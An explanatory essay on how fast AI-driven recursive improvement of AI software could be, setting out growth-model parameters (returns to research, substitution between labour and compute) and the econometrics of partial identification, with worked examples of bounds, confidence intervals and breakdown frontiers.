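# Bounding AI takeoff parameters when the data cannot pin them down

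## What are takeoff parameters, and what does it mean that data cannot pin them down?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems that do AI research speed up further AI progress. Economists and AI researchers study it with small mathematical models, mostly adapted from economic growth theory. In these models, a few numbers called takeoff parameters determine whether progress accelerates, holds steady or slows once AI systems do the research. The returns to research measure how much improvement a given increase in research effort produces. The elasticity of substitution measures how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Published estimates of both vary widely, partly because the historical record is short. But even a much longer record of the same kind would fit many different values.

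### The feedback loop

AI companies improve their systems through research, which takes labour. Once AI systems can supply some of that labour, improving them is like adding research staff, because a better system can handle more kinds of task, work faster, or run on less computing power, which lets the same chips run more copies. The added labour produces further improvements, which add more labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the version of this loop that runs through software, meaning algorithms, training data and code. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, but it has to wait years for factories to produce better chips. Part of the loop is already running. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research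 and development work under only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. They take the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that the computers can generate in a day. They then divide by the 500,000 or so tokens that a model produced in one benchmark on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as present ones, which could easily be wrong. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the case in which an AI system needs thousands of seconds of computation to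 match one second of expert thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

A sudden jump in staff speeds up research, but research may not keep speeding up, because improvements also get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether research keeps speeding up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

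| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed, if the number rises by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, the staff grows too slowly to keep up, and progress slows. If it rises by only half, each doubling of efficiency takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times then add up to a finite total, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The threshold between these two outcomes is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

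### The law of motion

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the same contest with an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technology in general. With research effort as the input, it reads:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls. If training a model to a fixed level of performance takes half the computation it took last year, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, based on the computation needed to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate of discovery, or how much A rises per unit of time. R is research effort, which combines research labour (L) and research compute (K),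 the computing power used for experiments. The constant c only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to research effort, meaning the percentage by which the rate rises when effort increases by one percent. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

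What β (beta) does is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of discovery into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = c·A^(−β)·R^λ

With effort held constant, each one percent rise in A lowers the growth rate by β percent. If β were zero, a fixed staff would deliver the same percentage improvement every year. If β is positive, the staff delivers a smaller percentage each year because it has already found the easier ideas. If β were negative, ideas would get easier to find as they accumulated, and a fixed human staff could produce accelerating progress without AI. Evidence from other industries strongly suggests that β is positive. Jones, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

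Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that research effort grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so that R = kA for some constant k. Substituting kA for R gives:

growth rate of A = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

A now appears only once, with the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, growth slows. This condition is usually expressed through the returns to research, r = λ/β, so that (with β positive) progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Forethought interprets r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. By that measure, the two columns of the toy model correspond to r of about 0.63 and 1.71 (own calculation from Forethought's paper counts, 1 divided by the base-2 logarithm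 of 3 and of 1.5).

Much depends on the step R = kA, which Chan and colleagues defend in two ways. If progress means that AI systems need less computation to run, proportionality is almost automatic, since halving the computation per AI researcher doubles the number of researchers. If progress means that systems need less computation to train, a company gets more capable researchers rather than more of them, and someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one brilliant one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and they call this assumption "potentially questionable". The effective number could instead rise faster or slower than A.

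An r above 1 does not mean that anything becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits, and nobody knows how far off those are. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought works through the case of r = 0.7, starting from a doubling time of one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes obvious.

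So far R has risen one for one with AI labour, and compute has played no part. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily research labour can replace research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard economic formula, R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ and γ is the weight on compute. If σ = ½ and the weights are equal, this reduces to R = 2KL/(K+L). With one unit of each input, R is 1, and raising labour to a billion units brings R to just under 2 (own calculation from the formula). Adding AI researchers can therefore at most double research effort if compute stays the same. Fixed compute limits R in this way whenever σ is below 1, so r above 1 is no longer enough. Whitfill and Wu show that growth can then accelerate without end only if β is negative, which they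 consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, there is no such limit and the condition is again λ > β. When σ is exactly 1, labour counts only by its weight, and the condition is (1−γ)λ > β. The condition therefore depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1, but when Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model to the same company records, they got one estimate well above 1 and another near zero.

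### Sampling error and lack of identification

More data may not settle these values, though it does reduce some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose someone wants to know the weights of two sealed parcels but can only weigh them together. The scale has a typical error of one kilogram, and the readings average 10 kilograms. After 100 weighings, the average is typically within about 0.1 kilograms of the true total, and after 10,000, within about 0.01. The remaining error in the total is sampling error, which more weighings can make as small as anyone likes.

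The readings do not determine the weight of the first parcel. It might be 2 kilograms, with 8 in the other, or 9, with 1 in the other. Both cases produce exactly the same readings, so even ten thousand weighings could not distinguish them. Statisticians call this a lack of identification. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes identification, which is about what can be learned from data, from statistical inference, which is about how to learn it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised this distinction in 1949 with a thought experiment that Manski (2026) quotes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Koopmans supposed that a researcher knew the probability distribution of the observations perfectly, as if from infinitely many of them, and asked what would still be unknown.

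Four terms follow from the example.

- A parameter is *point-identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would fix it at one value. The total weight of the parcels is point-identified.
- A parameter is *partially identified* if unlimited data of that kind would confine it to a set but not to one value. The weight of the first parcel lies somewhere between 0 and 10 kilograms.
- The *identified set* contains all the values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. For the first parcel it is the whole range from 0 to 10.
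- A *flat direction* is a way of changing several parameters together that leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Moving a kilogram from one parcel to the other is such a change.

The range depends on the stated assumptions as well as the readings. The range from 0 to 10 requires the assumption that no parcel has a negative weight. If the weights could be any numbers, their sum alone would not rule out any value for either parcel. Assuming that the first parcel is the heavier one narrows the range to between 5 and 10 without another weighing, but the narrower range is only as credible as that assumption. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on uncertainty in finance, gives a formal test for point identification, which is that two different parameter values must always imply different probability distributions for the data. If two values imply the same distribution, no observation can distinguish them.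 Economists met this problem early in the study of markets. Each recorded price and quantity marks a point where supply and demand cross, and a list of such points does not by itself reveal the shape of either curve.

Manski advises addressing identification problems with better data rather than more of the same kind. Weighing one parcel alone once, even on a bad scale, would help its owner more than another million joint weighings.

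The evidence on AI research is thin, and it also has flat directions. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations from four companies, each covering one company in one year. More years of data would reduce the sampling error, but they would not necessarily remove the flat directions. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each grown at a constant rate, the record determines the ratio λ/β but not λ and β themselves, because doubling both and adjusting c gives the same history. Doubling both also doubles λ − β, the exponent that governs how sharply an automated research effort would speed up or slow down. Chan and colleagues stress a second problem, which is that the computing power behind AI systems rose steeply throughout the years used to estimate r. Some of the progress attributed to research in those estimates may therefore have come from larger computers, or have been possible only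 because of them. Attributing a little more of the past progress to compute and a little less to research would fit the record equally well.

### From Good to the models of 2026

The idea of the loop is much older than the equation. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion does not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short. In the notation above, Good assumed that r is above 1 and that σ does not prevent an explosion. Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats it as an open problem about the returns on reinvested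 intelligence.

The equation came from a debate among economists that had nothing to do with AI. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce brings permanently faster growth, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones argued that this did not fit the record of the industrialised economies. In his modified model, ideas can get harder to find, and long-run growth depends on factors such as the growth of the population that supplies the researchers. Two decades later, Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones analysed AI as the latest stage of automation. They warned that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The worry about scarce compute is a special case of that warning.

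Tom Davidson joined these pieces into a full simulation in 2023. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation uses three production functions of the same family as Whitfill and Wu's formula, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Davidson ran it many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and reported the medians. At the time, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive labour was 2045, and the median time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them was 3.6 years.

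Most work since then has narrowed the question to software, with the stock of chips held fixed. Forethought asked in March 2025 whether r is above 1, and Whitfill and Wu turned to σ that August. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the single loop with a network of elasticities and asked whether the whole network is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, divides progress into gains that get more AI research out of each unit of compute and gains that shrink the share of tasks only humans can do. It also has a σ, assumed to be below 1, but this one describes substitution between research tasks, and the model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. Readers comparing values of σ across papers need to check which one each paper uses. In November 2026, *What Improves, Who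 Drives It*, a research roadmap for self-improving AI, still left to future work the question of whether gains compound from one generation of systems to the next.

All of these models need parameter values to predict how fast takeoff will be. When the data don't determine a value, the modeller has to make an assumption, often in the form of a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter chosen before using the data. Two forecasters can then agree on every observation and still disagree about whether takeoff lasts months or decades. Which claims about the speed of recursive AI improvement hold for every parameter value that the evidence of late 2026 allows, and which depend on the choice of prior?

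## How can one reason from a parameter known only to lie in a range?

Economists handle this situation with an approach called partial identification. An analyst first works out what the data imply with as few assumptions as possible, then adds assumptions one at a time and records how much each one narrows the range. The method is easiest to follow for a survey with missing answers, which is a much simpler problem than AI takeoff.

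### Worst-case bounds

Imagine that someone asks 100 AI researchers whether AI has doubled the speed of their work. Sixty answer, and 45 of them say yes. If none of the 40 who stayed silent would have said yes, the share among all 100 is 45%. If all of them would have, it is 85%. Everything in between is possible too, and the 60 answers cannot rule any of it out. As a formula:

share saying yes = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × u

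Here 0.6 is the fraction of researchers who answered, 0.75 is the fraction of respondents who said yes, and u is the fraction of nonrespondents who would have said yes. The survey determines every number except u, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces these worst-case bounds to a 1989 paper by Charles Manski on a similar problem, in which interviewers wanted to know how many homeless people had a home six months later but could find only some of them again. In both cases the width of the range equals the fraction of answers that are missing, so the survey's range is 40 percentage points wide. As with the two parcels, more data of the same kind would not narrow the survey's range, but persuading 20 of the silent 40 to answer would halve it.

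Any further narrowing requires an assumption about u. A few possibilities give the following ranges (own calculation from the formula).

| Assumption about the 40 who did not answer | Share saying yes among all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 45% to 85% |
| They are no likelier than the responders to say yes | 45% to 75% |
| Their rate is within 10 points of the responders' rate | 71% to 79% |
| Their rate is the same as the responders' rate | 75% |

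The assumption in the bottom row gives a single number, but it could easily be wrong. Researchers who get a lot out of AI might be keener to talk about it, or they might be too busy to fill in surveys. The survey responses can't refute the assumption, because it concerns only the people who didn't respond.

In 2003 Manski called this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. His *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* describes it as a dilemma, since stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. If the bottom row of the table is true, all the rows above it are true as well, so it cannot be more credible than they are. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, recommends reporting all the estimates, each with its assumptions, so that readers can stop at the row they find plausible. No row suits every case.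 *Inference with Imputed Data* makes this point about missing data in general, where what an analyst can learn depends on which assumptions are credible in the setting at hand.

The approach is much older than its name, and one of its first uses was on production functions, the kind of formula that takeoff models use to combine labour and compute. Tamer describes a 1944 study by Marschak and Andrews of two exponents that measure how much a firm's output rises with each of two inputs. If firms maximise profits in perfectly competitive markets, the two exponents must lie inside a triangle. Marschak and Andrews then assumed that the best firm was between four and five times as good as the worst, which made the region considerably smaller but did not narrow it to a single pair of exponents. Tamer also quotes a 1950 rule from Koopmans and Reiersøl that a model should rest on prior knowledge of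 the subject and not on the wish for a unique answer.

### Sharp and outer bounds

The range from 45% to 85% is *sharp*, meaning that it is exactly the identified set. An *outer* bound also contains the whole identified set, but it may include values that the data rule out. Analysts often produce outer bounds without noticing, by working out a range for each quantity separately and then combining the ranges as if the quantities varied independently.

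Suppose the 60 responders also report how much faster they work. Fifteen report less than a doubling, 30 report between double and triple, and 15 report more than triple. Since the other 40 could be anywhere, the number of researchers below double lies between 15 and 55, and the number below triple lies between 45 and 85. Each range is sharp by itself. But the second number must exceed the first by at least 30, because 30 responders reported between double and triple, so the two numbers cannot both be 55. Only about half of the pairs that fit the two separate ranges also meet this condition (own calculation). Molinari gives a similar example, in which a curve stays within its bounds at every point but cannot be the true distribution.

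One can make the same mistake with takeoff parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that the data fix r = λ/β at 1.2 and that λ lies between 0.5 and 1. Then β must lie between about 0.42 and 0.83, and r is above 1 for every pair of values consistent with the data. Someone who sees only the two separate ranges and divides their extremes will wrongly conclude that r could be anything from 0.6 to 2.4 and that progress might either accelerate or slow down (own calculation).

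Outer bounds are often much easier to compute than sharp ones, and sometimes they are good enough. If a conclusion holds everywhere in an outer set, it also holds everywhere in the identified set, which the outer set contains. A failure somewhere in the outer set is inconclusive, because it may occur only at values that the data exclude.

### Estimating a set from a sample

So far the 100 researchers have been the whole group of interest. If they are instead a random sample from a much larger group, the endpoints of 45% and 85% are only estimates, and sampling error adds to the uncertainty from the missing answers. *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer, 2007) gives a general method for handling both. It applies to any model that an analyst can write as a list of *moment inequalities*, which require the average of some quantity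 to be no greater than zero.

For the survey, the inequalities come from the lowest and highest answer that each researcher could have given. Let Y₁ be 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise, and let Y₂ be 0 for a no and 1 otherwise. A silent researcher therefore has Y₁ = 0 and Y₂ = 1. If θ (theta) is the true share and E means the average over the whole group, then:

E[Y₁] − θ ≤ 0 and θ − E[Y₂] ≤ 0

The next step is a function that measures how badly a candidate value of θ violates these conditions:

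Q(θ) = (max{E[Y₁] − θ, 0})² + (max{θ − E[Y₂], 0})²

Q is zero for every θ in the identified set and positive everywhere else. In ordinary estimation, the analyst also minimizes a function like Q, but looks for a single lowest point. Here the analyst wants every value of θ that minimizes Q.

The averages over the whole group are unknown, so the method uses the sample averages of 0.45 and 0.85 instead. A candidate of 60% satisfies both inequalities and scores zero, while a candidate of 95% exceeds the upper bound by 10 percentage points and scores 0.01. The estimate is the set of candidates whose score, multiplied by the sample size n, is at most some cut-off c. If c is zero, the estimate is the range from 45% to 85%.

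A higher cut-off allows for sampling error. To capture the whole identified set in 95% of samples, c must be the 95th percentile of n times the highest score of any member of the set. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimate this percentile by recomputing the score on many smaller subsets of the data. For the survey, a normal approximation gives a c of about 0.74 and a range from 36% to 94%. With 10,000 researchers and the same proportions, the range would be 44% to 86% (own calculation).

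The same steps work for several parameters together. Each inequality rules out some combinations of values, and the region that remains may be a polygon or have curved edges. Economic behaviour can supply the inequalities. For example, if a company chose one option over another, an analyst can infer that it expected at least as much profit from the option it chose.

Sets with no width in some direction are harder to estimate. In Molinari's example, one parameter must equal 2 exactly while another can lie anywhere from 0 to 6, so the identified set is a line segment. Sampling error tilts the estimated boundaries above and below the segment until they cross. Only the points in a small triangle then satisfy all the inequalities, and the estimate misses most of the true set. A cut-off that rises slowly with the sample size solves the problem by keeping points that narrowly violate the inequalities.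 A takeoff record that fixes λ/β, but not λ and β themselves, has an identified set of this shape.

When a model has many parameters, an interval for one of them taken from the joint region for all of them is also very cautious. In Molinari's example of a regression with ten coefficients, a 95% interval for a single coefficient normally extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, but one taken from the joint region extends 4.28. Statisticians have since developed methods that target the one parameter of interest directly.

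### Confidence intervals for the parameter

The range from 36% to 94% is designed to contain the whole identified set. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that an interval could instead aim to contain the one true share. If the identified set is wide, the true share can be near at most one end of it. If it is near the top, the estimated lower bound is very unlikely to exceed it, so the whole 5% risk of error can go to the upper end. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so an analyst needs to extend each end by only 1.64 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

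In the survey, the standard errors are about 5.0 points for the lower bound and 3.6 for the upper. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 35% to 92%, which covers the identified set. This differs a little from the previous range, which used the same margin at both ends. Extending each end by 1.64 standard errors instead gives 37% to 91%, which covers the true share (own calculation). The second interval is only slightly narrower because most of the width comes from the missing answers.

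The simple version of this interval breaks down when the identified set is narrow. If almost everybody answers, the true share is close to both ends at once, and an interval with 1.64 standard errors covers it only about 90% of the time. The interval would even be shorter than the standard one for a survey with no missing answers, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski therefore replaced 1.64 with a number C that depends on the estimated width Δ:

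Φ(C + √n·Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is the larger of the two bounds' standard deviations (for a single observation). C is 1.96 when Δ is zero and falls towards 1.64 as the set widens. At the survey's width of 40 points, C is already 1.64.

*More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2009) shows that the proof has a hidden assumption that the estimate of the range's width is extraordinarily accurate whenever the true width is close to zero. The assumption holds when the range comes from missing answers, because if everyone in the group would answer, everyone in the sample does, and the estimated width is exactly zero. It fails when the two bounds come from separate sources, such as when one dataset gives a lower bound on r and another gives an upper bound. Errors in the two estimates then make the width uncertain, and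 the estimated lower bound can even exceed the estimated upper bound.

Stoye corrected the interval by treating the width as zero whenever its estimate falls below a small threshold, which moves the critical value back towards the more cautious 1.96. The correction also accounts for the correlation between the errors in the two bounds. If the estimated lower bound is far above the estimated upper bound, the corrected interval is empty, which Stoye interprets as a sign that the model is wrong.

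Whether an interval should cover the parameter or the whole set depends on its purpose. Molinari cites an argument by Henry and Onatski that a policymaker who wants a decision to be safe across the whole range should prefer an interval that covers the set. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to know whether a claim about takeoff holds for every value the evidence allows.

### Breakdown analysis

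An analyst can also start from a conclusion and ask how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails. Take the claim that more than half of the 100 researchers would say yes. If the silent 40 resemble the responders, 30 of them would say yes and the claim holds. But it needs only six of them, for a total of 51, so it can hold even if the resemblance is very poor. A claim that at least 70 of the 100 would say yes needs 25 of the silent 40, so they would have to resemble the responders fairly closely.

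*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) extends this idea to more than one assumption at a time. Suppose the claim is now that AI really did double the speed of more than half the researchers, and suppose some of those who said yes were exaggerating. Each exaggerator has to be offset by one more silent researcher whose speed did double. With ten exaggerators, the claim holds only if AI doubled the speed of at least 16 of the silent 40, instead of six. Pairs like ten and 16 form a *breakdown frontier*, which separates the combinations of assumptions that guarantee the claim from those that do not.

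The frontier is point-identified even though the share is not, because its position depends only on the answers received. A random sample gives only an estimate of that position, so Masten and Poirier draw a cautious one-sided confidence band. In about 95% of samples, the conclusion follows from every combination of assumptions on the safe side of the band.

A breakdown calculation for takeoff can take one line. When σ is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for acceleration is (1−γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research effort. If r were 1.2, progress would accelerate for any γ below one sixth and slow down for any γ above it (own calculation). Two people who put γ at 5% and 15% would then both conclude that progress would accelerate, despite disagreeing about γ.

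### Bounds that seem too wide to use

The width of worst-case bounds shows how much the data leave unsettled. Many people at first consider such bounds useless, since a range from 45% to 85% does not even settle whether a majority of researchers would say yes. But the bounds also show how much an estimate can depend on assumptions. If one analyst reports 50% and another reports 80% from the same 60 answers, the whole difference comes from what they assumed about the 40 researchers who did not answer.

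The same data can also bound some statistics more tightly than others. If the survey had asked for exact speed-ups, the average across all 100 researchers would have no upper bound, because the speed-up of even one researcher who didn't answer could be arbitrarily large. But with 60% answering, the median across all 100 must lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the responders' figures, however extreme the missing ones are (own calculation from Molinari's formula for quantiles).

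A prediction can be much less uncertain than a parameter it depends on. Molinari's survey of the field describes a study by Norets and Tang of when a bus operator replaces its engines. Their assumptions about unobserved factors considerably affected the estimated costs and benefits to the operator, but had no noticeable effect on the predicted replacement decisions under changed conditions. Bounds can also cast doubt on a precise estimate. When Molinari and three colleagues studied households' choices of car insurance deductibles, they allowed for households having considered only some of the options. Their lower bounds on risk aversion were significantly below the point estimates in earlier work, which suggests that the earlier precision came partly from assumptions about which options households had considered.

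None of this helps when the answer changes within the range. In another study that Molinari describes, Iaryczower, Shi and Shum asked whether judges on US appeals courts make fewer mistakes if they deliberate before voting. Deliberation reduced mistakes for some parameter values in the identified set and increased them for others. In such cases an analyst can add an assumption, collect better data or choose a decision rule that works with a range. A prior would also produce a single answer, but the data could not correct how it distributes probability within the identified set.

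### Sets that are too narrow because the model is wrong

A wrong model can produce a range that is too narrow, which is the more dangerous problem because a narrow range looks like a good result. Worst-case bounds avoid this problem because they assume almost nothing. The data can never contradict some stronger assumptions, such as the assumption that researchers who did not respond resemble those who did. The data can contradict others, and when that happens, the identified set shrinks or becomes empty.

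Molinari explains how this happens with an example from Ponomareva and Tamer. Suppose an analyst knows only upper and lower limits for the average outcome at each level of another variable, and assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. The limits form a band, and the identified set contains every line that fits inside it. If the band curves enough, few lines fit, even if it is wide. If it curves a little more, none do. Just before that point, the analyst gets a very tight estimate from a model that barely fits the data. The same problem can arise with the law of motion for algorithmic efficiency, because it is a straight-line relationship between logarithms when λ and β are constant.

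Contradictory evidence can also make the interval misleadingly narrow. Suppose one dataset implies that r is at least 1.1 and another that it is at most 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.1. Extending both bounds by 1.64 standard errors gives an interval from 0.94 to 1.06, much narrower than either dataset justifies. If the first bound were 1.3, the interval would be empty (own calculation). A formal test of the model may not detect the contradiction when the interval is narrow but not empty, because the best available test in this setting checks only whether the interval is empty, as Stoye (2020) notes in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*.

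Outer bounds make this problem worse because they can hide the contradiction. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves, for a broad class of models, that when the identified set is empty, two researchers can find non-empty outer sets that do not overlap. Suppose the conditions require r to be at least 1.3, at most 1.35, at least 0.7 and at most 0.75. A researcher who uses only the first two gets an outer set from 1.3 to 1.35, and one who uses only the last two gets 0.7 to 0.75. Both results look precise, and neither researcher can tell from their own two conditions that the four cannot all be true.

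Statisticians have proposed several repairs, of which Stoye's is the simplest to compute. When the errors in the two bounds are independent, the analyst extends each bound by 1.64 standard errors as before, then takes a weighted average of the two bounds and extends that average in both directions by 1.96 of its own standard errors. The final interval includes everything in either range. For the conflicting datasets, it runs from 0.86 to 1.14 instead of 0.94 to 1.06 (own calculation from Stoye's formula). It can never be empty, but Stoye concedes that the value it is meant to cover may have no clear practical meaning if the model is wrong.

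*Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments (2018)* instead loosens all the conditions until some value satisfies them. If the model is correct, the loosening needed shrinks quickly toward zero as the sample grows. If it does not, the problem lies in the model. Molinari also describes a proposal by Masten and Poirier to report the *falsification frontier*, the smallest relaxations of the assumptions that make them compatible with the data. In the example with r, the two bounds are 0.2 apart. An analyst who distrusts only the first dataset would lower its bound until r could be 0.9, and one who distrusts only the second would raise its bound until r could be 1.1. Relaxing both bounds partway gives the values in between, so the frontier leaves open whether r is above 1 (own calculation).

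## What does steady past growth reveal about the speed of a takeoff?

Economists use the term balanced growth for a period in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency each grow at a constant rate. A record of balanced growth determines r but not λ and β separately, so it shows whether progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, but not how fast.

### Deriving the formula for r

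The derivation starts from the law of motion in its growth-rate form, with g_A for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort:

g_A = c·A^(−β)·R^λ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log g_A = log c − β·log A + λ·log R

The next step is to work out how fast each term changes over time. The rate of change of log A is the growth rate of A, the same holds for R, and the constant c drops out:

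rate of change of log g_A = λ·g_R − β·g_A

Growing effort pushes the growth rate up, and growing efficiency pulls it down. Under balanced growth g_A is constant, so the left-hand side is zero and the two forces cancel:

λ·g_R = β·g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

For example, if efficiency has grown at 60% a year and effort at 50%, r is 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues use this formula, with g_R as the average of the growth rates of staff and computing power, weighted by their shares of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, do much the same for OpenAI.

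An r of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, λ = 1.2 and β = 1, or λ = 2.4 and β = 2. The two forces cancel every year for all three pairs, and a suitable c makes each pair start at the observed growth rate. The three histories are then identical, however long the record. On a graph of λ against β, the values that fit form a straight line through the origin, which is the flat direction.

At the origin, both parameters are zero and efficiency grows at the same rate regardless of research effort. Balanced growth is consistent with this case, so the formula gives r only if we also assume that research effort matters. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the law of motion to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and could not reject a λ of zero at the usual significance levels. Most people will accept that research contributes to technology, but support for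 that assumption has to come from outside these data.

The formula also needs the growth rate to have been constant. If it was not, then:

g_A/g_R = r − (rate of change of log g_A)/(β·g_R)

The ratio of growth rates is then too low if progress has been speeding up and too high if it has been slowing down. The size of the error depends on β, which is unknown. Ho and Whitfill have only an average growth rate for AI software, so they assume that progress was steady. They consider the evidence for this quite weak, and they suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, r is higher than the formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues think past progress was smooth enough for the formula to be a reasonable benchmark, but they do not expect it to work once advances in AI start to speed up AI research.

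### The same r at different speeds

If AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to efficiency, A, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Since λ = rβ, the exponent equals β(r − 1). Its sign depends only on r, but its size also depends on β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

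Chan and colleagues use this to estimate how long a tenfold speed-up would take. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. After that, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

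The rounding is unnecessary. The doubling times form a geometric series in which each term is q = 2^−(λ−β) times the previous one, so n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q) months. The growth rate has risen tenfold when q^n has fallen to one tenth, which gives:

months to a tenfold speed-up = 4.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

When the difference is 0.39, the result is 4.05 divided by 0.237, or 17.1 months. The table applies the formula to four pairs of parameters, all with an r of 1.39 (own calculation from Chan and colleagues' figures).

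| λ | β | λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to a tenfold speed-up | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 | 87% | 32 | 130,000-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 82% | 23 | 3,900-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 76% | 17 | 370-fold |
| 2.80 | 2.02 | 0.78 | 58% | 10 | 19-fold |

Halving both of Chan and colleagues' parameters nearly doubles the time a tenfold speed-up takes, and doubling both cuts it to about ten months. At a tenth of their values, with r still 1.39, the same speed-up takes almost 13 years (own calculation). All of these parameter values fit a record of balanced growth equally well.

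The last column matters because r must eventually fall below 1. In Chan and colleagues' version, efficiency rises 370-fold before progress is ten times faster, which is less than the 700-fold rise that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for 2019 to 2026. With both parameters halved, efficiency has to rise 130,000-fold to reach the same speed. A slow acceleration could therefore much more easily reach some limit before progress becomes dramatically faster.

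If doubling the number of researchers can at most double the rate of discovery, λ is at most 1. With that assumption and an r of 1.39, a tenfold speed-up takes at least 23 months, which rules out the 17-month figure. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe estimates of λ above 1 as unrealistic, and attribute them partly to data too limited to estimate the individual exponents well. But the assumption sets no upper limit on the time. A λ of ¾, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses for the economy as a whole, would give about 30 months (own calculation).

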